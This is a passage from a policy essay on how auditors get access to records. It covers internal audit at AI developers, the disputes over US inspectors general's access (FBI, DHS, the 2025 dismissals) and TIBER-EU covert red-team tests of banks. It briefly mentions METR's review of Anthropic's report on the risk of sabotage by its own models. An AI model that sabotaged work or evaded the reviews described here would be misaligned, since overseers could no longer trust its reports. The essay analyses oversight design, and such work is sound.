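Companies can also choose who does the work. An in-house function is staffed mainly by employees, and an outsourced one by an outside firm. In a co-sourced function, an internal team controls the charter and the plan but brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The ratings in the table are Gomez and colleagues' own judgements, not measurements.

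| Arrangement | Credibility as independent | Specialist knowledge | Protection of secrets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | High | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
| Co-sourced | High | High | Medium | The two groups must agree who owns each finding and share information securely |
| Outsourced | High | Medium | Low | The firm knows the company less well and may also want to sell it other services |

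The choice need not be permanent. The British online bank Monzo had a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. For AI developers, Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists. The most sensitive material could then stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief audit executive alone.

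That arrangement protects secrets, but it can leave the specialists dependent on other people's accounts. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. A reviewer in this position needs somebody inside the company to check the answers. An auditor whose access is guaranteed by the board could do that independently, but if the team that wrote the answers also checks them, the outside reviewer gains very little.

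### What the EU code requires and what companies have disclosed

The European Union's AI Act contains no rules on internal audit, as Schuett notes, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to calling for it. The code is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who led its drafting on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The relevant chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose failures could harm society.

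Under Commitment 8, a company that signs the code must assign responsibility for managing these risks. Gomez and colleagues explain that this includes assurance, which means checking whether the company's methods for finding, reducing and monitoring the risks are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a guide from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists five levels of responsibility: the body that supervises management, the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as auditors, and external assurance providers. The guide marks the last two "if available".

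The commitment therefore requires companies to assign the job but, on Gomez and colleagues' reading, lets them decide who does it and how to organise the function. Two companies could both comply even if auditors at one read the raw logs and auditors at the other mostly read summaries. To judge how far to rely on a signatory's assurance, a reader would need to see its audit charter or whatever it uses instead.

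Neither Schuett nor Gomez and colleagues identify a leading AI company that had publicly described an internal audit function with these powers. Schuett also found no sign that the leading developers had a chief risk officer or a board committee on risk. The closest example he mentions is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose task is to show how the company's safety strategy could fail. He cites it as an example of technical work that auditors might do and does not describe it as an internal audit function. Neither work covers 2026, so a company may have set up such a function after they were written.

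Stock market listings could also lead AI developers to adopt internal audit. Gomez and colleagues describe it as standard at listed companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. But Schuett points out that internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. A newly listed developer's audit department could check the accounts well and never examine tests for dangerous abilities, so the scope set in its charter would matter more than whether the department exists.

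### Boards that founders control

A guarantee from the board is of limited use if the board won't confront the chief executive. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Surveys of auditors help show how often this changes what they report. The problem is worse at a company led by a powerful founder, because an auditor who appeals a reviewed team's decision may be appealing to the person who set the launch date.

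The Standards allow this outcome. If an organisation has no separate governing body, the Institute of Internal Auditors lets "board" mean whoever is in charge, which can include the head of the organisation. The chief audit executive must then document how this structure limits the function's independence, but doing so does not give the auditors anyone to appeal to.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is evidence for both sides. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them. After protests inside the company and a public outcry, some directors had to resign. Schuett uses the episode to show how much harm can follow when a board and its executives have different information, although he says it is hard to know what an internal audit function would have changed. Independent findings might have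 given the directors a stronger case. But the episode also shows that a board with the formal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to uphold that decision, and an auditor's protection depends on the same power.

Defenders of internal audit can respond by pointing to outside checks. At Anthropic, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove some of the directors, which could make the board less dependent on the company's leaders. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires an outside assessment of every audit function at least every five years, though that is a very long time in AI. Schuett himself recommends outside auditors as a complement, and expects that governments will eventually have to regulate because companies cannot be relied on to adopt such measures voluntarily. These checks strengthen the arrangement by adding people whom the board does not control,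 but a weak board's guarantee still gives little assurance by itself.

### Skills and the pace of releases

Few people have experience in both AI and internal audit. An auditor who does not understand a training pipeline depends on the engineers to explain it, even if the charter grants access to it. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing, and co-sourcing is a third option.

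The best-qualified recruits are likely to come from the safety and training teams, and the 12-month rule bars them from auditing their own recent work. According to Gomez and colleagues, major models appeared roughly every 110 days, so an engineer could miss about three releases before becoming eligible to audit a safeguard they had built. Companies can partly avoid this problem by assigning recruits to systems they did not work on. They can also begin with governance and system audits, where ordinary audit and security skills cover much of the work.

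The same pace makes it hard to finish an audit in time to be useful. Even the "rapid assurance" reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, about 40 to 50% of a 110-day gap, and provide only limited assurance. Auditing every release in full would take a lot of staff time on both sides, including from safety teams that are already short of time.

Schuett replies that a delay that exposes a bad risk assessment benefits society and may benefit the company too. He notes that Alphabet's share price fell 9%, or about $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that a rushed release can be expensive, but it is weaker support for internal audit, because an audit of risk management would not necessarily have caught a chatbot's factual errors.

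Gomez and colleagues offer a more practical reply, which is to audit different things on different schedules. A company could review its governance once a year, recheck its riskiest controls after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, and use software to monitor logs continuously. Auditors could then examine the release process before a launch instead of auditing each model during one. Continuous monitoring also reduces requests to busy engineers. However, someone has to build and maintain the data feed, and if the reviewed team does this, auditors need to check the feed too.

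### Files without candour

A charter can require an engineer to attend an interview, but it cannot make them volunteer information the auditor has not thought to ask for. Volunteered information matters because documents often describe how people should work rather than how they do. Gomez and colleagues cite the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. Auditors usually need to watch people work, or hear from them frankly, to discover such gaps.

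Formal powers can even make people more guarded. Research on audits of computer systems, which Schuett applies to AI, finds that audits go better when the people being audited reply quickly and the two sides trust each other. He expects some initial suspicion at AI companies, which have little experience of internal audit and sometimes already have divisions between product and safety teams. An auditor who reports every late reply to the board will probably get prompt answers with very little information in them.

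The best reply is that auditors with guaranteed access can be patient. Because they don't need a team's goodwill to keep that access, they can use their powers rarely and spend time learning how the team works. They can also check one person's account against the logs and what colleagues say, which makes evasive answers riskier.

Schuett adds that auditors could receive concerns from whistleblowers, although this is not typically part of their job. Staff might trust auditors more than they trust other departments because auditors are independent of management. Staff could also show them confidential material without sending it outside the company. In California, SB 53 protects certain disclosures to a covered colleague with authority to investigate the problem, and an auditor responsible for catastrophic risks could plausibly qualify. An engineer who said nothing in a formal interview about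 a skipped test would then have a safer way to mention it later.

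## The case for access guaranteed by law: inspectors general

A board that guarantees an auditor's access can also withdraw it, so the guarantee offers little protection at a company whose chief executive controls the board. Inspectors general in the US government have a right to their agency's records, and the head of the agency cannot withdraw that right because Congress wrote it into law. Most agencies seem to have honoured it for about three decades. Since 2010 government lawyers have disputed what it covers, and since January 2025 the president has dismissed many inspectors general.

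### The design of the 1978 act

The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed an office inside many federal agencies to audit and investigate each agency's "programs and operations". An inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the agency's head, but the head generally may not stop them from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation. This description comes from a Department of Justice (2015) legal opinion that was part of a later dispute.

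Section 6(a)(1) of the act entitles the inspector general to "all records" and other material the agency holds on the programmes under review, and the agency must hand them over on request. Inspectors general can also take sworn testimony, hire their own staff and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents. Subpoenas are mainly useful against contractors and other outsiders. Within the agency, the inspector general relies on the right to records.

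Inspectors general must keep the agency's head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. The head can fix a problem quickly, and Congress can hold hearings or change the agency's budget if the head does nothing. An internal auditor whose board sides with management usually has no equivalent of Congress to turn to.

The act also bars agency heads from giving an inspector general any of the agency's "program operating responsibilities", so inspectors general should not end up auditing programmes they ran. An AI company that applied this rule to its safety team would have to separate the people who build safeguards from the people who test them.

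When Congress extended the act to the Justice Department in 1988, it let the Attorney General take control of a review, or stop it, to protect sensitive information about matters such as undercover operations and ongoing investigations. The Attorney General must take responsibility for that decision by giving written reasons to the inspector general, who must send them to Congress.

### The FBI's objections

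Before 2010, the Justice Department never questioned its inspector general's legal authority to see its records, according to *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* (Horowitz, 2015). Michael Horowitz was the inspector general when he gave this testimony to the Senate, so he was a party to the dispute. He said the department had given his office some of its most sensitive files, including material on the Soviet and Russian spies Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the surveillance programme that followed them, and that his office had handled all of it properly.

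In 2010 and 2011, lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the department, concluded that the inspector general should not have grand jury material (evidence that prosecutors present in secret to the jurors who decide on criminal charges), the contents of wiretaps, or certain consumer credit information. They also identified about ten other categories, such as medical records, information about sources, and anything covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

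Grassley (2015), in *Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, linked the change to the inspector general's recent and embarrassing finding that the FBI had misused "exigent letters", emergency requests for telephone records. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish the motive, and the lawyers' objections rested on real privacy laws.

The objections affected at least nine reviews. They included two investigations into whether the FBI had retaliated against whistleblowers, and reviews of how agencies shared information before the Boston Marathon bombing and how the Drug Enforcement Administration handled confidential sources. Horowitz's office eventually received the records in every case. But the delays sometimes lasted months, and Horowitz usually had to raise the matter himself with the head of the agency, the Attorney General, or the Deputy Attorney General.

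The department also introduced a procedure that let the Attorney General or the deputy permit access to the three disputed kinds of information, but only after deciding that the review would help them manage the department. An investigator who wanted to examine a decision by those leaders would first have had to persuade them that it would be useful to them.

The FBI also claimed that it could check requested material for relevance before releasing it. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which represents inspectors general across the government, had objected to this in a 2011 letter that it later sent to Congress (CIGIE, 2015). The council noted that the prosecutors responsible for some of the disputed grand jury material had already approved its release. Screening for relevance causes problems even when the screener is honest. The screener has to know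 what the investigator suspects in order to judge what is relevant, and the investigator never sees the rejected documents that might have changed the inquiry.

In May 2014 the Deputy Attorney General asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, to settle the question. In August, 47 inspectors general wrote to Congress about the dispute. Congress responded in December with Section 218, a clause in the department's 2015 budget. The clause barred the department from spending that money to deny its inspector general "timely access" to records, except under an express limitation in the Inspector General Act. The inspector general had to report any breach to Congress within five days.

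The FBI kept to its legal position. Grassley told the Senate that Congress had received four reports of breaches in February and March 2015 alone, and Horowitz said two of them concerned whistleblower retaliation. The records still did not arrive on time under Section 218, but refusals became much harder to hide because Congress heard about each one while the review was still under way.

### Whether "all" meant all

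On 20 July 2015, the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that privacy laws already allowed the inspector general to see the information they protected in most reviews. It also concluded that when those laws forbade disclosure, the word "all" in the Inspector General Act did not override them. For example, a routine financial audit would probably be too remote from criminal law enforcement to justify access to wiretaps.

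Their reasoning began with a conflict between legal duties. The Inspector General Act required officials to hand over everything, but the wiretap law exposed them to civil and sometimes criminal penalties if they disclosed a recording without authority, and a knowing breach of grand jury secrecy could be contempt of court. An official who relied on the word "all" in the Act and was wrong could be punished personally.

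The lawyers resolved the conflict with two rules that courts use to interpret laws. First, courts do not assume Congress has removed a strong privacy protection unless it clearly says so. In *Illinois v. Abbott & Associates* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to infer that an antitrust law opened grand jury material to state attorneys general. Second, a specific law normally prevails over a general one. The wiretap law specifies who may receive a recording and for what purpose, whereas section 6(a)(1) covers every kind of record an agency has.

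The privacy at stake also belonged largely to other people, such as grand jury witnesses and people whose calls the government had recorded, so the FBI could not simply waive it to make a review easier.

The act's history also supported the lawyers. The Senate committee's 1978 report said that access would be "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes". The Senate had also removed a House-passed clause that would have exempted inspectors general from some limits in the Privacy Act. This is probably the best evidence for the department's reading, because Congress had considered a privacy exemption and left it out.

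The inspector general's office had good arguments too, and the opinion called them "substantial". One was that the act makes an inspector general's requests for information from other agencies subject to "any existing statutory restriction", but contains no such words about records from the inspector general's own agency, which suggests that Congress left them out deliberately. The department's lawyers accepted that this was plausible, but replied that an inference is not a clear statement.

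The office also pointed out that the Attorney General could stop a review by giving written reasons. It argued that Congress would hardly have created this careful procedure if officials could withhold records without it. The lawyers answered that Congress had added the procedure ten years after the original act, and that the procedure covered different material from the privacy laws.

Members of Congress objected on practical grounds. Grassley said that legislators had chosen "all" to avoid listing every exception, and that the opinion would force them to name dozens or hundreds of secrecy laws. Horowitz cited early research that found over 1,000 laws with disclosure restrictions. But Grassley overstated the difficulty. The opinion mentioned that Congress could instead say the right applied "notwithstanding any other law", although it warned that even this might not always be enough.

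The lawyers also found Section 218 unclear. Its phrase "express limitation" could mean only limits aimed at inspectors general, or it could include the privacy laws. Since both readings were plausible, the lawyers held that Congress had not clearly overridden those laws. The legislators who wrote Section 218 replied in a joint letter that this interpretation of their intentions was "wrong".

The opinion was more defensible as a reading of the 1978 text than its critics allowed, but its practical effect was severe. It left department employees to decide, request by request, whether the law permitted disclosure. For grand jury material, a government attorney had to judge that disclosure could help with the attorney's own criminal law enforcement work. The Office of Legal Counsel is also part of the Justice Department, so the department's own lawyers had decided how much of it the inspector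 general could review.

The Attorney General and her deputy had each promised to help the inspector general seek a change in the law, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Statement Regarding OLC's July 23, 2015 Opinion* (2015).

### The Commerce audit and the repair of 2016

The uncertainty had already reached other agencies. The Commerce Department refused to give its inspector general records for an audit because its lawyers, who said they were relying on guidance from the Office of Legal Counsel, thought disclosure might break another federal law. CIGIE reported that the inspector general could not complete the audit as a result. According to Grassley, the department had cited the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion in June 2015 as its reason for withholding material, before the opinion was final. The unfinished Commerce audit is stronger evidence of harm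 than the late reviews in the FBI cases.

CIGIE also feared that the opinion would make witnesses less open. Agency staff could share information freely before because they knew the law required it. Once lawyers disagreed about the law, an employee who handed over a document might later be accused of disclosing it improperly. A clear right of access therefore also protects witnesses.

Congress fixed the wording with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which the Department of Justice quotes in an editor's note added to the opinion. Inspectors general now have a right to "timely access" to all records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a law "expressly" refers to inspectors general and limits their access. Grand jury material has its own procedure.

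Before the change, an inspector general had to show that Congress meant to override a secrecy law. Afterwards, an agency that wanted to withhold a record had to find a law that mentioned inspectors general. Even with bipartisan support for the inspectors general, the change came about six years after the FBI's first objections, and few AI models stay in service that long.

A legislature giving AI investigators a similar right could avoid much of this dispute. Developers hold users' private conversations, business partners' secrets and material covered by non-disclosure agreements, and the developers' lawyers could argue that each limits a general right to "all records". The law would need to say which confidentiality rules give way and how the investigator must protect the information. It would also need someone other than the developer's lawyers to settle disagreements, preferably within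 days.

### Refusals at Homeland Security

The clearer wording did not end refusals. On 2 March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Congress in a letter that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office for several months. The letter lists 11 instances, several of which concern direct access to databases. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached it to a letter of his own.

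| What the inspector general wanted | What the department did | Effect, according to the inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| An immigration enforcement database that his office had used for about ten years | Revoked access in November 2025 | The office lost data it had used in many audits and to decide what to examine next |
| A database of staff and contractors eligible to see classified information | Revoked standing access in September 2025 | Investigators must ask case by case, which takes time and can reveal whom they are investigating |
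| Secure Flight, a system for screening airline passengers | Supplied extracts but refused direct access | Auditors could not validate the extracts |
| BorderStat, a store of data on border crossings and inspections | Refused direct access | Auditors could not judge for themselves whether the data were complete or reliable |
| A restricted intelligence programme whose owner had approved access | Refused to carry out the final admission step | It impeded a review related to the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump |

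According to the letter, the most serious case is a criminal investigation with national security implications. Cuffari's office asked for access to a counterintelligence database on 3 April 2025. In July the department promised access if the Director of National Intelligence authorised it. The office obtained that authorisation on 5 September, but the department's intelligence branch still refused. Cuffari said the department had proposed conditions that would have revealed details of the investigation to people who did not need to know them and might have some connection with the suspects.

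The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied that the office needed to justify its requests further, under a test with "six distinct variables". He described the office as seeking "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to all the department's systems, and warned of "fishing expeditions". Cuffari denied asking for unlimited access. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, denied blocking his work and said he only needed to provide details of what he wanted.

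The department's concern was reasonable, because a database of everyone eligible to see classified information would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and each additional login creates some risk. The access clause also lists records, documents and other materials but not logins, so a department could argue that an extract satisfies it. But an extract contains only what the reviewed agency selected, and an auditor who cannot compare it with the full database has no independent way to find out what is missing.

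The department's position is harder to defend on the reasons it gave. Under the 2016 wording, it could cite a law that expressly limits the inspector general's access. Separately, section 417 of title 5 of the US Code lets the Secretary limit access or end a review to protect national security and similar interests. According to Cuffari, Percival's letter cited no law expressly limiting his access, and Noem had not used section 417.

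If Noem had formally decided to stop a review, she would have had to give written reasons, and Cuffari would have had to report them to the president and Congress. Asking for more justification had much the same effect on the investigation without creating that record. Noem did ask Cuffari for a list of all his pending work, including criminal investigations, so she could consider whether to end any of it. In a February 2026 letter to Noem, Senator Tammy Duckworth complained that the department's general counsel had reminded the inspector general's staff of section 417, which no DHS secretary had ever formally used.

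After Noem lost her post, her successor, Markwayne Mullin, encouraged staff to cooperate with the inspector general, according to The Daily Beast. Hesson and Shepardson reported for Reuters in June 2026 that Mullin and his deputy had met the inspector general's office, which had several active investigations. Better relations with a new secretary may well help, but they also mean that the inspector general's daily access still depends partly on who runs the department.

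Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), met similar resistance when it reviewed how six agencies had protected their data from misuse by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two of the agencies challenged the GAO's authority to investigate. The auditors could not establish how far DOGE's access had extended or whether its staff had followed security rules. The GAO is outside the executive branch, so this case shows that an investigator's independence from an agency does not by itself make the agency hand over its records.

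### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, with a "substantive rationale" that includes detailed, case-specific reasons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House personnel office sent a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut the inspectors general off from their devices, networks and buildings. The right of access to "all records" belonged to the office, so they lost it when they were dismissed.

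Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued. Government lawyers argued that the president could remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", according to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive. They pointed out that the law's notice requirement is in a different sentence from the power of removal. They also argued that limits on removal conflict with the president's constitutional control of the executive branch. The White House had called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

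On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). A court normally orders reinstatement only to prevent harm that it cannot repair later. If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress his reasons and removed them 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that being unable to work for those 30 days "is not irreparable harm".

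Reyes also doubted whether Congress could limit the president's power to remove inspectors general. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. In July 2026 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the inspectors general's case as ongoing.

The notice rule was a modest protection, since it required the president only to explain a removal and wait a month, not to prove misconduct. The wait would still have given Congress time to object and the inspectors general time to finish or hand over sensitive work. The rule failed because the president ignored it and the court had no useful way to restore the lost month.

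Somebody must be able to remove an investigator who is incompetent or abuses their powers. But the White House did not explain the individual removals of 2025, so nobody outside it could tell whether there was a good reason for any of them.

### How removal weakens the right

A dismissed inspector general's successor has the same legal powers but may be less willing to use them. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that Cheryl Mason was senior adviser to the secretary of Veterans Affairs before becoming the department's inspector general. Someone who makes that move may have to review decisions they helped to shape and the work of people they know. A cooling-off period for inspectors general, like the 12-month rule for internal auditors, would address this conflict without limiting the president's power to dismiss them.

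The president can also replace an acting inspector general with another employee of an inspector general's office. At the Education Department, acting inspector general René Rocque told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. The president later replaced the office's acting head, according to Government Executive. The timing doesn't prove that he did so because of the report, but other acting inspectors general could reasonably conclude that reporting a refusal of access might put their positions at risk.

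Presidents and agencies can also weaken the offices through their budgets. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the administration put a hold on funding for the inspectors general's council in 2025, and that dismissals had reached nearly 20 by June 2026. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff in July 2026 than at the end of 2024, according to a figure from the non-profit Partnership for Public Service cited in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). At Homeland Security, Cuffari's office had to wait for a gap in the department's funding to end before resuming talks about further refusals.

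Inspector general offices in Cabinet departments also issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 financial year than in the average first half from 2020 to 2024, according to Katz and Alms. This fits the view that the dismissals weakened oversight, but smaller offices would publish less under any leader, and report counts don't show whether the remaining reports are as critical as before.

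Cuffari's letter, however, is evidence that the threat of dismissal does not silence every inspector general. He had been in office since 2019 and kept his job when the president dismissed 17 of his colleagues. He knew he could be next, but he still accused his own department of obstruction in writing and listed each refusal.

His legal right also made the accusation much stronger. Without it, he would have been asking for a favour, and the department could have replied that it was busy or that the data were sensitive. Because the act allows only two grounds for refusal, he could show Congress that the department had used neither. Similarly, in the FBI dispute, the right did not get Horowitz the records promptly, but it gave him a clear breach to report, and Congress eventually changed the law.

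That benefit depends on an inspector general willing to report a breach and a Congress willing to act on it. Both existed in 2015 and 2016. When the president can remove the inspector general and Congress is slow or divided, the right of access mainly creates a public record of what the agency refused to show. That record can help a later investigator, but it comes too late for anyone who needed the finding before a decision.

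AI companies could avoid part of this weakness. Judge Reyes's doubt about removal concerned the president's constitutional authority over executive branch officials, which no private employer has. Laws already restrict why companies may dismiss staff, as California's SB 53 does for some AI whistleblowers. A law could therefore give a company's safety investigators a right to records and strong protection from dismissal for using it, including a quick way to regain their jobs.

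## The case for access arranged through a go-between: security red teams

Security red teams get their access through a control team, a few insiders who arrange the test without telling the defenders. The defenders therefore can't delay a login or prepare a tidy selection of records. Testers who embarrass the defenders also don't need their goodwill to get access for the next test. An inspector general, by contrast, has a legal right to records but still has to ask the agency for them, so the agency knows what is under review and can decide how quickly to answer.

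A red team's access is also narrow and temporary. The team asks for permission to attack particular systems for a fixed period, and afterwards it removes its tools and deletes any passwords it obtained. Executives who would never let outsiders look around a payment system all year may agree to that. By contrast, Homeland Security's lawyers complained that their inspector general wanted continuous access to every system.

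Red teams also produce evidence of whether the testers reached their target and whether the defenders noticed, without relying on the defenders' account.

### How a European bank is tested

The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes a common method for such tests. National authorities choose whether to adopt it. Separately, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", which imitates the attackers most likely to target them. They must do so at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), follow TIBER-EU closely. The ECB (2025) tells the large banks it supervises that DORA and its technical rules take precedence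 where they differ from TIBER-EU.

The bank's board delegates authority for the test to a control team lead. The lead picks the rest of the team, and a test manager from the public authority must approve the choice. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the team as small as possible. The team must work separately from both the testers and the defenders, and it usually includes a senior executive to whom the lead can take problems in confidence.

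The control team then writes a scope document. It lists the bank's critical functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm the bank or put it in breach of its legal obligations, and the computer systems that support each one. For every system in scope, the team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to reach. The board approves the document and the authority validates it.

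An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios, and the lead selects at least three. The testers turn these into a plan that includes the rules of engagement, which cover allowed and forbidden methods, the timetable, and emergency contacts. Their contracts should forbid, among other things, bribing or threatening staff and attacking systems outside the scope. Both the control team and the test manager must approve the plan and any later change to it.

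The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report to the control team and the test manager every week. The European Commission wants the defenders not to know about the test because people who expect one are more alert than usual, which would distort the result. If the bank warns them, the authority may withhold its attestation, the formal confirmation that the test met the requirements.

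Defenders who detect the testers will probably treat them as real criminals. The control team normally lets the defenders respond, since their response is part of the test. It steps in if the defenders are about to do serious damage, for example by shutting down critical servers, or if somebody reports the attack to the police. It needs to hear about incidents early to do this, so its members include people who receive the most serious alerts. It can pause or stop the test at any time.

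When the attack phase ends, the lead tells the defenders what happened. The testers deliver their report within four weeks. The defenders then write their own, comparing each of the testers' steps with what the defenders detected and citing the log entries that support it. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase, the two sides go through the whole test together. They also hold a joint exercise on weaknesses the test found and questions it could not cover.

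The defenders therefore explain themselves after the testers have written their own account. An ordinary safety review often begins with the reviewed team's explanation, and the investigator has to work out later which parts were true.

### Three ways to begin

A red team can start with no inside help, as an outsider would. It can start with credentials that the organisation supplies, which security testers call an "assumed breach" because the test assumes that an attacker has already got in. Or it can work with the defenders from the beginning, which the EU documents call "purple teaming".

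| Starting point | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reliance on the reviewed side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inside help | Whether an outsider can get in, and whether the defenders notice | How well the inner systems would hold up, if the testers never reach them | Low during the test, though insiders still set the scope |
| Supplied credentials | How far an intruder could go, and whether anyone would notice | How hard it is to get in | Moderate: somebody must choose a realistic starting point |
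| Jointly with the defenders | Why a defence failed, and whether a repair works | Whether the defenders would have noticed unprompted | High: the defenders know the plan and explain their own systems |

TIBER-EU tests combine the three. They begin covertly, but if testers get stuck or run short of time, the control team can give them a "leg-up" in the form of access or information. The control team plans likely leg-ups in advance. It must not hand over the flag itself or switch off security controls, and the final report must list every leg-up. The bank should supply only information that an advanced attacker could have found with more time. Joint work during the covert phase is a last resort and needs the authority's approval.

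US military tests show why starting inside can be worthwhile. The Defense Department's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), pays for red teams to attack military networks during exercises. In the 2023 financial year, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, outer defences were effective at most of the commands and services it assessed, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded. A team that started outside and was stopped there might have reported favourably on the same networks.

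The office's red teams can also start an exercise inside the network without relying on the defenders for a login. Some of them work on military networks for long periods and pass the access they gain to the team taking part in a particular exercise. An organisation that can afford two teams could do the same, and nobody would have to guess what a realistic starting point looks like.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

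A go-between can grant only the access it has authority to grant. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a security company, to test its buildings and computer systems. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reports that the contract let the testers enter restricted areas under false pretences, but not force doors open or interfere with alarms. The state asked Coalfire not to warn local police and did not warn them itself.

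Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, set off an alarm at the Dallas County courthouse early on 11 September. They waited for the police and showed them a letter of authorisation with the names and mobile numbers of state employees. The deputies called some of these contacts and seemed satisfied. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and decided that the men had broken the terms of their contract, a claim Coalfire partly disputed. One contact had not answered the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission to physically enter buildings. DeMercurio and Wynn spent nearly 24 hours in custody on burglary charges, with bail set at $100,000.

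The sheriff's larger objection was that he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The state courts hired an outside law firm to investigate, and its findings, which the Associated Press (2019) reported that October, partly supported him. The courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether this extended to the rest of the building. The contract was also ambiguous about testing after business hours. The investigators found no deception by the court administrators or Coalfire. They thought the greatest problem was that both had failed to consider the effect on the counties, which provide the courthouses' security.

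Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The two men sued, and on 21 January 2026 Dallas County and Leonard agreed to pay them $600,000, according to their lawyer's statement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). He also wrote that legal immunity protected the state courts, which had hired them. The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. It supports their claim that they were not burglars, but as an agreement between the parties, it did not decide who had the power to authorise a test of that building.

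The letter failed because it came from a body with unclear rights over the premises, and because the people it named could not confirm the terms in the middle of the night. TIBER-EU addresses both problems. The bank must confidentially inform any other organisation involved in the test, and an outside supplier can have its own member on the control team. The control team lead also needs a deputy, so that somebody with authority is always available. In Iowa, one trusted person at the county who knew about the test could have vouched for the men without alerting the sheriff's deputies beforehand.

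The case also shows how a badly authorised test can cause later investigators to lose access. In October 2019 the Iowa Supreme Court banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. It also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the court administrator to approve each one personally, after hearing from sheriffs and others. The new approval process addressed the confusion over authority, but the ban prevented testers from checking how well courthouses were protected against burglars at night. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that they got into every building they tested, and that officials trying to calm the political dispute ignored the weaknesses the pair had found. They now run a security business and have an interest in fewer restrictions, but their criticism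 of the ban is reasonable.

An AI company that rents its servers from a cloud provider could run into the same problem, because it may not have the right to let anyone attack them. The Defense Department already has this problem. DOT&E reported that limited access to suppliers' infrastructure had prevented independent tests of the commercial clouds that hold some of the department's classified data, even though its main cloud contracts require such tests. TIBER-EU advises banks to write permission for testing into their contracts with suppliers, which is much easier to do before signing than afterwards.

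### Who chooses what to leave out

The control team has interests of its own. According to the ECB, its senior member is typically the executive in charge of operations, information, technology or information security. That person may well be the defenders' boss, and a bad result could reflect on them. The bank also selects and pays the testers, so using a go-between makes them dependent on the bank's executives instead of the defenders. A testing firm that hopes for more work has little reason to fear the defenders, but it may not want to upset the executives who hired it.

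A control team that wanted a good result could leave the weakest systems out of the scope. TIBER-EU makes this harder in several ways:

- The scope document must explain why it leaves out any critical function, and both the board and the authority see the explanation.
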